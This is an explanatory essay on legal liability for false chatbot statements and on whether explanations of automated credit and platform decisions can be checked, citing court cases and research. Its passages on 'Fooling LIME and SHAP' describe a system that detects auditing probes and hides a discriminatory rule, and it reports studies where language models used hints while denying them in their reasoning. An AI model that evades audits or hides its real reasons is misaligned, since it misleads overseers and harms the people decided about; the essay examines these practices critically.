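In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that it should not protect a chatbot's provider, because the chatbot itself generates the false sentence. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in the first American libel case about ChatGPT to reach judgment.

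### Does a warning excuse the error?

That case began in May 2023, when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by an American gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. He first pasted in parts of the complaint and got accurate summaries. When he then pasted in a link, ChatGPT replied that it could not open it, but when he tried again it produced a summary saying that the complaint accused a radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzling the foundation's money. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl established this within about an hour and a half and never published the claim.

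Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the text as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong. He also had the real complaint and had just received a message from ChatGPT that it could not read the link.

The ruling therefore gives weaker support to warnings as a defence than it may seem. The neighbour who reads that a court declared the applicant bankrupt may see the same general warning, but has no court file to check the answer against and no particular reason to doubt it. A court following the Georgia judge's reasoning could still find that the neighbour reasonably believed the claim.

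Volokh thinks a general warning should rarely protect a provider. A newspaper that prints an accusation can be liable even if it adds that the accusation may be untrue, because readers may still believe and act on it. He also points out that AI companies promote their products as reliable. In his tests, ChatGPT supported false accusations with quotations it had invented and attributed to real news organisations, which makes an answer look more trustworthy than a rumour.

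In Munich, Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court accepted that users can check, but held that this doesn't release a speaker from liability. German law applies the same principle to newspapers whose front page makes a false claim that the article inside corrects, because many people read only the front page. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that an overview would be of little use if people had to read every linked page.

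Evidence about user behavior supports the Munich court. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that people click on links less often when an AI summary appears. If the claim is invented, there may be no page where users can check it. The Hamburg court went further and thought that users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts.

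The two courts might agree with the Georgia judge about Riehl, who was an unusually well-informed reader. But a German court asks how an average reader would understand the text, so what one journalist knew would matter much less there. A clear warning beside a particular claim, such as a note that no source supports it, would be a better defence than a standard disclaimer at the bottom of the screen. It would also help chatbots show their uncertainty, as Wachter and her colleagues want.

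### Must the company be at fault?

In Germany, someone who only wants a false statement to stop does not have to prove fault. The Munich court said so expressly, so it did not matter whether Google had designed its AI carefully. By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. This did not help Google, because the old claims might reappear and Google had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if they did.

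The judges left open the possibility that Google has to check an overview only after somebody complains about it. They did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained and Google had not compared the text with its sources. The doctor in Aachen had also written to Google first. These cases give good support for a duty to correct a reported error, even one that is not immediately obvious, but they don't clearly establish liability for an unreported error.

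Unlike an injunction, damages generally require at least negligence under German law. An injunction may still be more useful than damages to the doctor, who wanted people to stop reading about a conviction that was not his. It would be less useful to somebody who had already lost a job because of the false answer.

English courts can award libel damages even when the publisher was not at fault. In 1908 a newspaper printed a humorous sketch about a churchwarden named Artemus Jones who was in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. A barrister of that name sued, and the paper said it had invented the character. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910) the House of Lords upheld an award of £1,750 because readers could reasonably think the sketch was about the barrister, even though the paper had not meant him. The error is similar when a chatbot produces text linking a real person to an invented crime.

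The Defamation Act 2013 has since made such claims harder. A claimant in England must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation, and a business must show serious financial loss. The applicant may fail this test if only one neighbour reads about the invented bankruptcy and does not repeat it, though she would have a better case if that neighbour worked for her bank.

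American law requires more because the First Amendment protects free speech. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, a public official who sues for libel must prove "actual malice". This means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, not that the speaker acted out of spite. The Supreme Court later extended this rule to other public figures. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, but if the statement involves a matter of public concern, she can recover only for harm she can show unless she also proves actual malice.

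Walters failed under either standard. The judge considered him a public figure, and nobody at OpenAI had known about the false sentence. She also found no negligence, because OpenAI had presented evidence of its efforts to reduce such errors. Walters argued that a careful company would not release a system that invents accusations. The judge reasoned that this argument would make OpenAI negligent merely for operating ChatGPT, whatever precautions it took. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual harm, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

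The activist Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has got further with his suit against Google, filed in Delaware in October 2025 over answers from its chatbot Bard and its successors. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he alleges that they spread false accusations of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. She wrote of "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided this first stage under ordinary precedents.

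At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would justify a claim. The decision therefore doesn't contradict the one in Georgia, where the judge had seen the evidence. Starbuck will still have to prove fault, and one of his theories is that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model. He says he learned this from the chatbot. Before the parties had exchanged any evidence, the judge would not rule out that the chatbot could examine its own programming. The chatbot's statement is weak evidence, because a chatbot able to invent an assault could also have invented this explanation.

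Starbuck also makes a more conventional argument, based on his account that he warned Google about the answers before he sued. Volokh suggested this approach in 2023. A company usually knows nothing about a particular false answer, but it can no longer plead ignorance once the person concerned has reported the answer with evidence. If the company makes no reasonable effort to block the claim and the chatbot repeats it, a jury could find that the company knew. In practice, this comes close to the duty that the Munich court considered, although an American claimant could win damages.

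When a private person sues, Volokh would also compare the chatbot's design with safer ones, as courts do with cars or machinery. A provider might be negligent if it could easily have checked that a quotation existed before displaying it. This argument has grown stronger since Riehl's conversation with ChatGPT, because chatbots now routinely search the web. A provider will find it harder to defend a chatbot's accusation of murder if a quick search would have shown it to be unfounded.

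A lawsuit against Google could test this. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued in 2025 over an AI Overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. He had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. The company says customers cancelled contracts after seeing the claim, and it is seeking more than $100 million. Google moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court. If Wolf River counts as a private company and can prove that it lost those customers, it won't face the two biggest obstacles that defeated Walters.

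The false claim that the applicant had gone bankrupt resembles an older American case even more closely. In the 1970s the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet told five of its subscribers that a Vermont building contractor, Greenmoss Builders, had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old employee had confused the contractor with one of its former workers. A jury awarded $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, and in 1985 the Supreme Court let the award stand without proof of actual malice, because the confidential credit report did not involve a matter of public concern. An American in the applicant's position could cite this ruling to claim damages without proving exactly how much the false statement had harmed her, but she would probably still have to show that the provider was careless.

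Google also relied on free speech in Germany, where the constitution strongly protects opinions. The Munich court treated the claim about dubious business practices as an opinion and accepted that a foreign company can invoke this freedom. But it gave Google's interest little weight because an algorithm had produced the text, which did not express anyone's conviction. The judges regarded the overviews mainly as a business activity. They also thought an opinion deserves less protection when it rests on false facts, as this one did. The false facts would have counted against a newspaper columnist who made the same mistake too, though the court might have given her interest slightly more weight.

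The strongest practical objection to these rulings is that a company that cannot guarantee accuracy might withdraw from a country where it is liable for every error. Techdirt points out that Google could remove AI Overviews from its German search page and still offer a search engine, whereas a chatbot has nothing to offer without its generated answers. Google told the Munich judges that liability would make AI in search impossible, but gave them no evidence. If companies only have to act after a complaint, as in the German cases against Google, the burden depends on how many people complain and how reliably a company can stop its model from repeating a claim in new words.

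### Does the business that uses the chatbot answer for it?

Many companies answer customers through chatbots they did not build. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could fly first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page where the airline said it did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt paid full price for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied in time, but the airline refused his request.

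Air Canada admitted that its chatbot's words were misleading and offered the customer a $200 coupon. When he took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 the tribunal called this argument remarkable because it seemed to treat the chatbot as a separate legal person. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

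Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required him to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him false or misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. The airline owed him a duty of care because he was its customer. The tribunal did not accept that he should have opened the link, because a customer has no reason to think one part of a website is more accurate than another. It awarded him C$650.88, roughly the difference between the two fares. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

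The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada helped Moffatt by presenting no evidence about how it had built or tested the chatbot. Another company might show that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly, though the tribunal did not say how much testing would be enough. But few lawyers would expect a court to accept that a chatbot is responsible for itself. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, published a draft legal statement on AI harms in January 2026. The draft starts from the position that an AI system has no legal personality in English law, so only a person or an organisation can be liable.

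English law would make some claims like Moffatt's easier. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, if a false statement leads someone to enter a contract with a business, the business must prove it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 can also turn what a trader tells a consumer about a service into a term of the contract. A customer who relied on a chatbot's account of the refund rules when booking could then demand the refund itself, even if the trader had not been careless.

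Suppose the invented lender puts a chatbot on its website, and the chatbot tells a customer that she can repay her loan early without a fee. She signs the contract because of this, and the lender later charges her a €200 fee for repaying early. Like Moffatt, she can show the false statement, her reliance on it and the exact sum she lost. The lender, as deployer, would normally be liable to her. Whether it can recover the €200 from the provider depends on their contract, and standard terms often leave such risks with the deployer.

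A business can also become responsible for a false statement from a chatbot that it merely consults. If an employee of the lender asks a chatbot about the applicant and copies the invented bankruptcy into her file, the lender is the controller of a false record. It then has its own duties of accuracy under the GDPR, which it can't avoid by naming the chatbot as its source. In the Hamburg order, the court held xAI liable as the operator of the account on which the statement appeared. This suggests that another company that let a chatbot post under its name would also be liable for the chatbot's false statements, even if it had bought the model from somebody else.

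### Errors that damage no reputation

The claims in these cases require different things, but nearly all of them depend on harm to a reputation or a loss of money.

| Claim | Must the statement damage a reputation? | Must the company be at fault? | Must the claimant prove a financial loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German order to stop a false statement | In practice, yes | No | No |
| English libel | Yes, seriously | No, if the company is the author or main publisher | Only if the claimant is a business |
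| American libel, private person | Yes | Usually at least negligence | Not always, but she usually has to show some actual harm |
| American libel, public figure | Yes | Knowledge or recklessness | Not always |
| Negligent misrepresentation | No | Negligence | Yes |

The Munich publishers lost on one point because they had the burden of proof. The overview also named a debt-collection firm that they supposedly worked with. Google had to prove that damaging claims were true, but the court did not think that merely working with such a firm would hurt the publishers' reputation enough for that rule to apply. The publishers therefore had to show that the claim was false, and their sworn statement did not mention it. The court refused to prohibit the claim, so Google may repeat it even though nobody has established whether it is true.

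A chatbot's false statement that companies always need explicit consent under the GDPR damages nobody's reputation. Competition law might help in a few such cases. In September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court considered a complaint from a group of doctors about an AI Overview on penis enlargement (heise online, *Lawsuit against Google AI*). The doctors lost because the court did not consider the overview false when read as a whole. But the court accepted that an objectively false one "could constitute an unreasonable obstruction" of other businesses by a dominant company, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*. This protects doctors who lose patients to a wrong answer, but a patient who chooses the wrong treatment because of it would need another claim.

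False explanations of decisions fit these rules especially badly. When the lender tells the first applicant that it refused her because of low income, it writes only to her. Libel requires that someone else receive the statement, and a low income is hardly disreputable anyway. She would have to rely on negligent misrepresentation, where her chances depend on what was wrong with her file.

If the missed payment belonged to another customer, she may be able to prove a loss. Suppose she believed the letter and borrowed €10,000 elsewhere for a year at 9 per cent instead of the lender's 6 per cent. A truthful letter would have led her to the false entry, and with her correct score of 560 she would have got the cheaper loan. The false explanation therefore cost her €300 in extra interest. She would still have to persuade a court that a lender owes a duty of care to someone it has turned away, whereas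 Moffatt had an easier case because he had bought a ticket.

If the missed payment was really hers, she has lost nothing a court could measure, because the lender would have refused her whatever reason it gave. She may have spent months trying to earn more when she should have waited, but that would be hard to price. The applicant who moved house is in the same position if the lender also blames her income, since a truthful letter would only have told her she needed eight more months at her address.

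Data-protection law covers part of this gap. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a false answer to a request to explain an automated decision is unlawful even if it caused the person no harm. But either applicant would have to find out that the lender's explanation was false before complaining about it, and the letter about her income looks just like a true one.

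## Can an explanation be checked against the system it describes?

The letter that gave the first applicant's income as the reason for the decision was not faithful to how the system made that decision. It was plausible, though, because most people expect a lender to consider income. She had no reason to doubt the explanation and could not have discovered the problem by rereading the letter.

An inspector with access to the lender's software could check the explanation. The inspector enters her application, confirms that it scores 515, changes her income from €24,000 to €48,000 and runs the formula again. The score is still 515, so the letter's explanation is wrong. If the inspector then removes the missed payment, the refusal becomes an approval.

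Larger models need more careful testing. The inspector should check the score as well as the decision, since a factor can lower an applicant's score without changing the outcome. Testing only one other income may not be enough, because a model could ignore income below €50,000 and reward it above that. The altered file also has to describe a possible person, since the result for a 25-year-old with 40 years at the same address reveals little about how the model treats real applicants.

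Nobody can try every combination of hundreds of features by hand, so companies use software to estimate which ones mattered, and those estimates can also be wrong.

### Attribution methods

LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, estimate how much each feature contributed to a result. Both run the model on many altered versions of a person's file and record how the output changes, so neither requires access to the model's internal workings.

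LIME then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the real file. For the lender's formula, it would find that each month adds two points, each missed payment subtracts 45, and income has no effect. This answer is exact because the formula is a weighted sum. For a complicated model, the weighted sum is an approximation that holds only near that one file.

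SHAP takes the difference between a person's score and an average score and divides it among the features. The result depends on which people the company includes in the average.

| | Points for months at address | Points for missed payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first applicant | +60 | −45 | 515 |
| Average of all applicants | +100 | −9 | 591 |
| Average of applicants who only just passed | +52 | −9 | 543 |

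Compared with all applicants, a woman who was rejected lost 40 points for time at her address and 36 for her payment record, so time at her address looks like the main reason. Compared with people who only just passed, she gained 8 points for time at her address, and only the missed payment counted against her. Both explanations are correct, but the second is much more likely to make her check her file.

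Different explanation methods can also contradict each other about the same decision. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists, 84 per cent of whom had run into such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) points out that data scientists in this position have little evidence about which explanation to trust, if any. It proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. Companies would then face fewer choices between conflicting explanations, but two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

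A company can also deliberately make these methods give misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagined a lender that wants to use a biased model but has to let regulators test it. Using data on 1,000 German loan applicants, they wrote a rule that judged applicants only by gender. They then trained a second program to tell real files from the altered ones that LIME and SHAP generate, which often combine values in ways that real files don't. The combined system applied the gender rule to files it identified as real and switched to a harmless rule about the loan rate as a percentage of income when it detected an altered file.

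They repeated the experiment with race in two American crime datasets. The table shows how often each method failed to rank the real factor first.

| Data | What the hidden rule used | LIME failed | SHAP failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |
| 6,172 Florida defendants | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 American communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |

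In most of the German cases, someone the system had judged by gender would have received an explanation related to income. The disguised system matched the original gender rule every time when built to fool LIME, but hiding the rule from SHAP changed some decisions, and the match fell to 80 per cent of the German files. Researchers were still working on defences against this attack in 2025 (*SHLIME*).

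The system still decided real files by gender, so an auditor could probably have exposed the rule more simply by comparing its decisions on real men and women. The auditor would need the company's records of past decisions, which an explanation tool does not supply.

### Counterfactuals and useless advice

A counterfactual explanation is easier to verify than an attribution, because an inspector can make the stated change and see whether the applicant now passes. The search that finds the explanation can run the same check before anyone sends the letter.

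But many explanations give a reason without implying that changing it would change the decision. Suppose the lender replaced its formula with two rules, refusing anyone with a missed payment and anyone with less than 36 months at their address. The applicant would fail both. A letter that mentioned only the missed payment would be true, but if she had the entry deleted and reapplied, the lender would refuse her again.

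*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) measured how often language models write explanations like this. The study covers seven sets of rules, three of which decide who qualifies for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. Because the rules are exact, a program could calculate which changes would reverse each refusal. Twenty models, including recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote 141,750 explanations.

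In one public-housing case, a family had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home, either of which made it ineligible. Google's Gemma-4-12B cited the right regulation but mentioned only the assets. The family could have brought its assets under the limit, reapplied and been rejected because of the home.

When a refusal had several reasons, 37 per cent of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason cited nothing the person could change to get a different result. Checking whether the stated reasons were true barely helped to identify these failures. The strongest commercial models cited facts that could reverse the decision in 92 to 99 per cent of refusals with several reasons, much more often than the rest, but most of the reasoning models tested fell below 80 per cent when four or more independent reasons applied.

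These percentages describe test cases that Arunkumar V drew from all possible combinations of facts, so they do not show how often real families get useless advice. The standard instruction also asked for only two to four sentences. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped nearly all the open models, and a benefits office could start doing that immediately. It could also have a strong model judge whether acting on the letter would work, since this caught failures that a correctness check missed.

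### A language model's own reasons

In those experiments, the models described decisions that a separate set of rules had made. A lender could also let a language model make the decision and then ask it why. The answer is more text from the same model, and the reasons in it may not be the ones that produced the decision.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with cues pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that the user thought the answer was A. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models still wrote step-by-step arguments for their answers, but only one of the 426 explanations for biased answers that the researchers reviewed mentioned the cue.

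*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later experiments on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Some wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" when the question contained a hint, and then used it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models have replaced all of these, and their rates may differ.

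Researchers also disagree about what such tests measure. One alternative is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it does not, the model may not have used that reasoning to reach its answer. By this measure, reasoning in one family of models became more faithful up to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and less faithful in larger ones. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions that interpretation because a capable model may get an easy question right with or without the reasoning, so the test may partly measure how capable the model is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it does not mention the hint. This is a fair point, since any summary has to leave something out, but an explanation is of little use to an applicant if it omits what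 decided her case.

Tests on credit data have mostly compared a model's stated reasons with SHAP. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats the stated reasons as "unverified rationales" and any mismatch as a warning against using the model. This is sensible, but SHAP has its own weaknesses, so a mismatch does not prove which account is wrong. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) made a similar comparison with four small models on data about bankruptcies and loan repayment. Given one borrower who had repaid and one who had not, the best model ranked them correctly about 67 per cent of the time and the worst 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even a faithful explanation would therefore describe a prediction not much more accurate than a guess.

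A lender can limit the language model to putting an auditable ranking of factors into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) concludes that this is what the models do best in credit, and that they should not replace the method that produces the ranking. But they can get even this wrong. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a credit-risk system of this kind, built as the literature recommends, whose explanations failed a minimal check of faithfulness. The paper notes that readers prefer a language model's prose to a table of numbers, which makes errors in the prose worse than errors in a table. It recommends a separate step to check the text before anyone relies on it.

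An inspector can still test a model that reads whole documents by changing one thing at a time. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models identical CVs with different names and asked, among other things, how qualified each candidate was. If the ratings differ consistently, the name affected them, whatever reasons the model gives. An inspector has to repeat the question many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

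### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that companies should use models people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, because one that was always right would be the model itself. She thought a readable model could usually predict about as well as a black box from data such as payment histories. In her best-known example, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use.

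Rudin's approach is the best reply to the claim that faithful explanation is impossible. The German credit bureau SCHUFA has moved in this direction with its 12-factor score. The approach is harder to apply to photographs or free text, which have no short list of features to read.

A readable model also does not guarantee an accurate letter. The invented lender's formula has two terms and is easy to follow, yet the lender still wrongly blamed the applicant's income. The lender would also have to record her data, the formula version, the score and the letter so that an auditor could rerun the case. It could automate the test by removing or improving each factor a letter mentions and holding back any letter whose reasons have no effect on the score.

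### The American rule on reasons for refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give its true reasons. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

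The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal consumer regulator, gives the official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*. The comment requires a lender's reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and does not let the lender omit a principal reason. The letter about income breaks this rule. A language model's explanation would also break it by omitting the factor that decided the case, even if everything in the explanation was true.

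In other ways the rule requires less than the EU's right to an explanation. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, the CFPB says a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence", so the applicant who moved house could receive only those three words as an explanation.

Lenders can also choose how to select the reasons. They may compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people at or slightly above the pass mark. The SHAP example used the same two comparisons, and the first applicant's time at her address was her biggest problem under one and no problem under the other. With only two factors, a lender using the first comparison would probably list both. With hundreds, it has to choose among them, since the CFPB thinks more than four reasons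 are unlikely to help.

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. A footnote warned that tools like LIME and SHAP only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

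The regulator's second circular, released in September 2023 and later printed in the Federal Register (2024), concerned the official sample form and its checklist of common reasons. A lender may not tick the closest reason if the real one is missing from the list. If an algorithm turned someone down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender saw the profession as a sign of future income. The hypothetical lender has an even weaker excuse, because time at an address is less closely related to income than a profession is.

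The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the CFPB withdrew 67 documents because it no longer wanted to issue guidance, and it did not question the content of any of them. The circulars never imposed duties of their own. The regulation and the official interpretation remain, so giving a false reason is still unlawful.

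The regulator may have restated its position since. In *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, the risk-management executive Andrew Liput (2026) reports that it issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. According to him, the circular says that lenders remain fully responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons when they use complex or "uninterpretable" models. His summary closely resembles the 2022 circular, so he may have confused the two. It does not mention tools that approximate a model.

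Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the regulation no longer recognises claims based on disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than another. The main changes it lists do not affect the duty to give reasons, so an American applicant can still demand the true reason for a refusal, but she has fewer grounds under this regulation for challenging that reason.

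### Lenders caught giving false reasons

Investigators have caught lenders giving false reasons, but by looking inside the companies. In November 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million in penalties and redress. According to the CFPB, staff had refused credit cards to people whose surnames looked Armenian and lied about why. When one employee asked colleagues how to cover up the discrimination, the answer was to cite suspected credit abuse. The false reasons came from employees rather than an algorithm. The CFPB ended the order in October 2025, after the bank had paid (CFPB, *Citibank, N.A.*).

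A case against the student lender Earnest is closer to the problem of machine explanations. In a July 2025 settlement, the company paid Massachusetts $2.5 million over several allegations, including discrimination. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, employees chose reasons for refusal from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out factors that the lender's models used, such as the rank of an applicant's school, and employees picked another reason if the real one was missing.

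Earnest also used a model to generate reasons for refusals automatically. When this model failed to find a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the applicant was refused by the lending model, without being able to see how that model had produced the result. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted nothing.

The settlement requires much of what defenders of faithful explanation recommend. Earnest must have methods to ensure that its lending models are interpretable, and must be able to validate each reason in each notice. It must keep records of its automated decisions for four years, and its data for each application must include the inputs, the model's prediction and how the company used that prediction. The state can ask for the raw data. These terms bind only one company, but they show that a regulator can demand explanations that can be checked.

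### What a European or British court could order

In the EU, a lender that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to the regulator or court. A court then needs someone who can test it, and the Vienna court appointed an expert in CK's case over the refused €10-a-month phone contract. A court dealing with the first applicant's letter could also appoint an expert to reproduce her score of 515, try several realistic incomes, remove the missed payment, and report what changed. She would then learn whether the letter was true without seeing the formula.

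To guard against a disguised model like the one Slack and colleagues built, the expert should run the tests on the system that makes the real decisions and compare the results with past files. Other customers' files are personal data, so the expert might have to examine them without showing them to her.

English courts can order a party to disclose relevant documents, allow expert evidence and restrict who sees confidential material, so a judge could have an expert inspect a scoring system. But most disputes of this size would be small claims, where the ordinary disclosure rules do not apply and a party needs permission to use an expert. The expert's fee could easily exceed the €300 in extra interest that the false letter cost the first applicant. A regulator can spread that cost over many customers, because it could use one inspection of the formula to check every letter that gave income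 as the reason.

Any inspection depends on what the lender has kept. CK's dispute lasted for years, long enough for many companies to update their models several times. If the lender has overwritten the version used to refuse the applicant, the expert can test only its successor, which may treat income differently. The EU's AI Act will eventually require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, much less than Earnest's four years. The GDPR already requires the lender to be able to demonstrate that it complied. A judge could therefore hold the missing records against the lender instead of expecting the applicant to prove how a deleted model worked.

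## Do individual complaints correct faulty systems?

Experts seldom test a lender's formula until somebody complains about it. European data-protection law requires an impact assessment before some risky processing, but it relies heavily on the people affected to access their data, correct it and object to its use. They usually discover an error after it has harmed them. Wachter and Mittelstadt want companies to justify risky inferences before using them widely.

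There is a good case for relying on individuals to report errors. A loan applicant whose file wrongly includes a stranger's missed payment knows her own payment history better than any inspector does, and a lender that makes few mistakes has few complaints to answer. A duty to justify every system in advance would burden careful companies as much as careless ones, and a company can write a plausible justification for a bad system.

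The case for prior justification is that a complaint usually corrects only one file. If the applicant who moved house persuades a loan officer to overrule her score, the formula will still turn down the next person who has just moved. People who don't know that a formula was involved, or don't have time to complain, get no correction.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

A group of London drivers asked the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola how their software managed them. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), they wanted to know how the companies matched drivers with passengers, calculated fares and scored the likelihood of fraud. Ola's drivers also asked about their "earning profile" (WageIndicator's *April 2023* lists their requests). The drivers took both companies to court in Amsterdam in 2020, with support from the British App Drivers & Couriers Union.

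Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that three of them received no details of the allegations. Uber told the court that its software used dozens of rules to look for fraud, and that two employees in its risk team then made the final decision. The first court accepted that the employees were meaningfully involved. On that view, Article 22 did not apply, and the drivers had no right to learn the logic behind the decisions.

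In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in three of the four cases. It found that the human reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act" (quoted by Fountain Court Chambers). Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions, or that they had enough information and authority to overrule the software. It also had not given the three drivers a chance to put their side. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview before closing the account.

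The court ordered Uber and Ola to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and the weight of those factors "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. The Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion almost two years later in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The companies claimed trade secrecy, but the court held that it could not justify withholding everything. However, the court applied the right to disclosure only to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that software can be crucial even when a person formally makes the decision, and prefers the broader reading that Austria's regulator adopted in 2020.

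Uber then gave the drivers more information about the human review, which the court had already dismissed, and again argued that the decisions had not been automated. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had failed to explain its decisions to two of the drivers. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber owed them €4,000 for each of the 146 days it had delayed by then. The judge refused to cap the penalty and thought Uber might be withholding information deliberately. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports that she found the explanation to the third driver sufficient.

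Two drivers supported by a union and a specialist lawyer still had no proper explanation three years after going to court. Few people who are denied a loan or a phone contract could keep up a dispute for that long.

A separate, collective complaint led to a much larger penalty. In 2020 a French human-rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The case passed to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings. Uber is appealing. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling,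 *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

The regulator says that Uber has since stopped the practice. The infringements it found ran from 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). They ended before both the appeal ruling and the fine, though the lawsuits and the French complaint may have influenced Uber earlier. None of the fine goes to the drivers. Such penalties are also rare. The Dutch regulator imposed fines in 0.03 per cent of its cases between 2018 and 2023. Many complaints, including those against OpenAI, have waited a long time for any decision.

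### How organisations answer requests

Most people who ask a company for their data never reach a court, so their success depends on what the company sends them. For *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?*, Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020) asked the makers of 225 mobile apps for personal data in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, 15 to 53 per cent of vendors fulfilled the request, and 19 to 26 per cent were unreachable or did not reply. Between 7 and 13 per cent of responses contained deceptive or misleading statements. Compliance fell between May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and the end of the study.

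More recent figures are no better. *Digital Omnibus reality check* (noyb, 2026) covers 121 access requests made since 2018, with no more than two cases per company.

| Result | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory answer | 20 | 16.5% |
| Incomplete answer | 65 | 53.7% |
| No answer | 36 | 29.8% |

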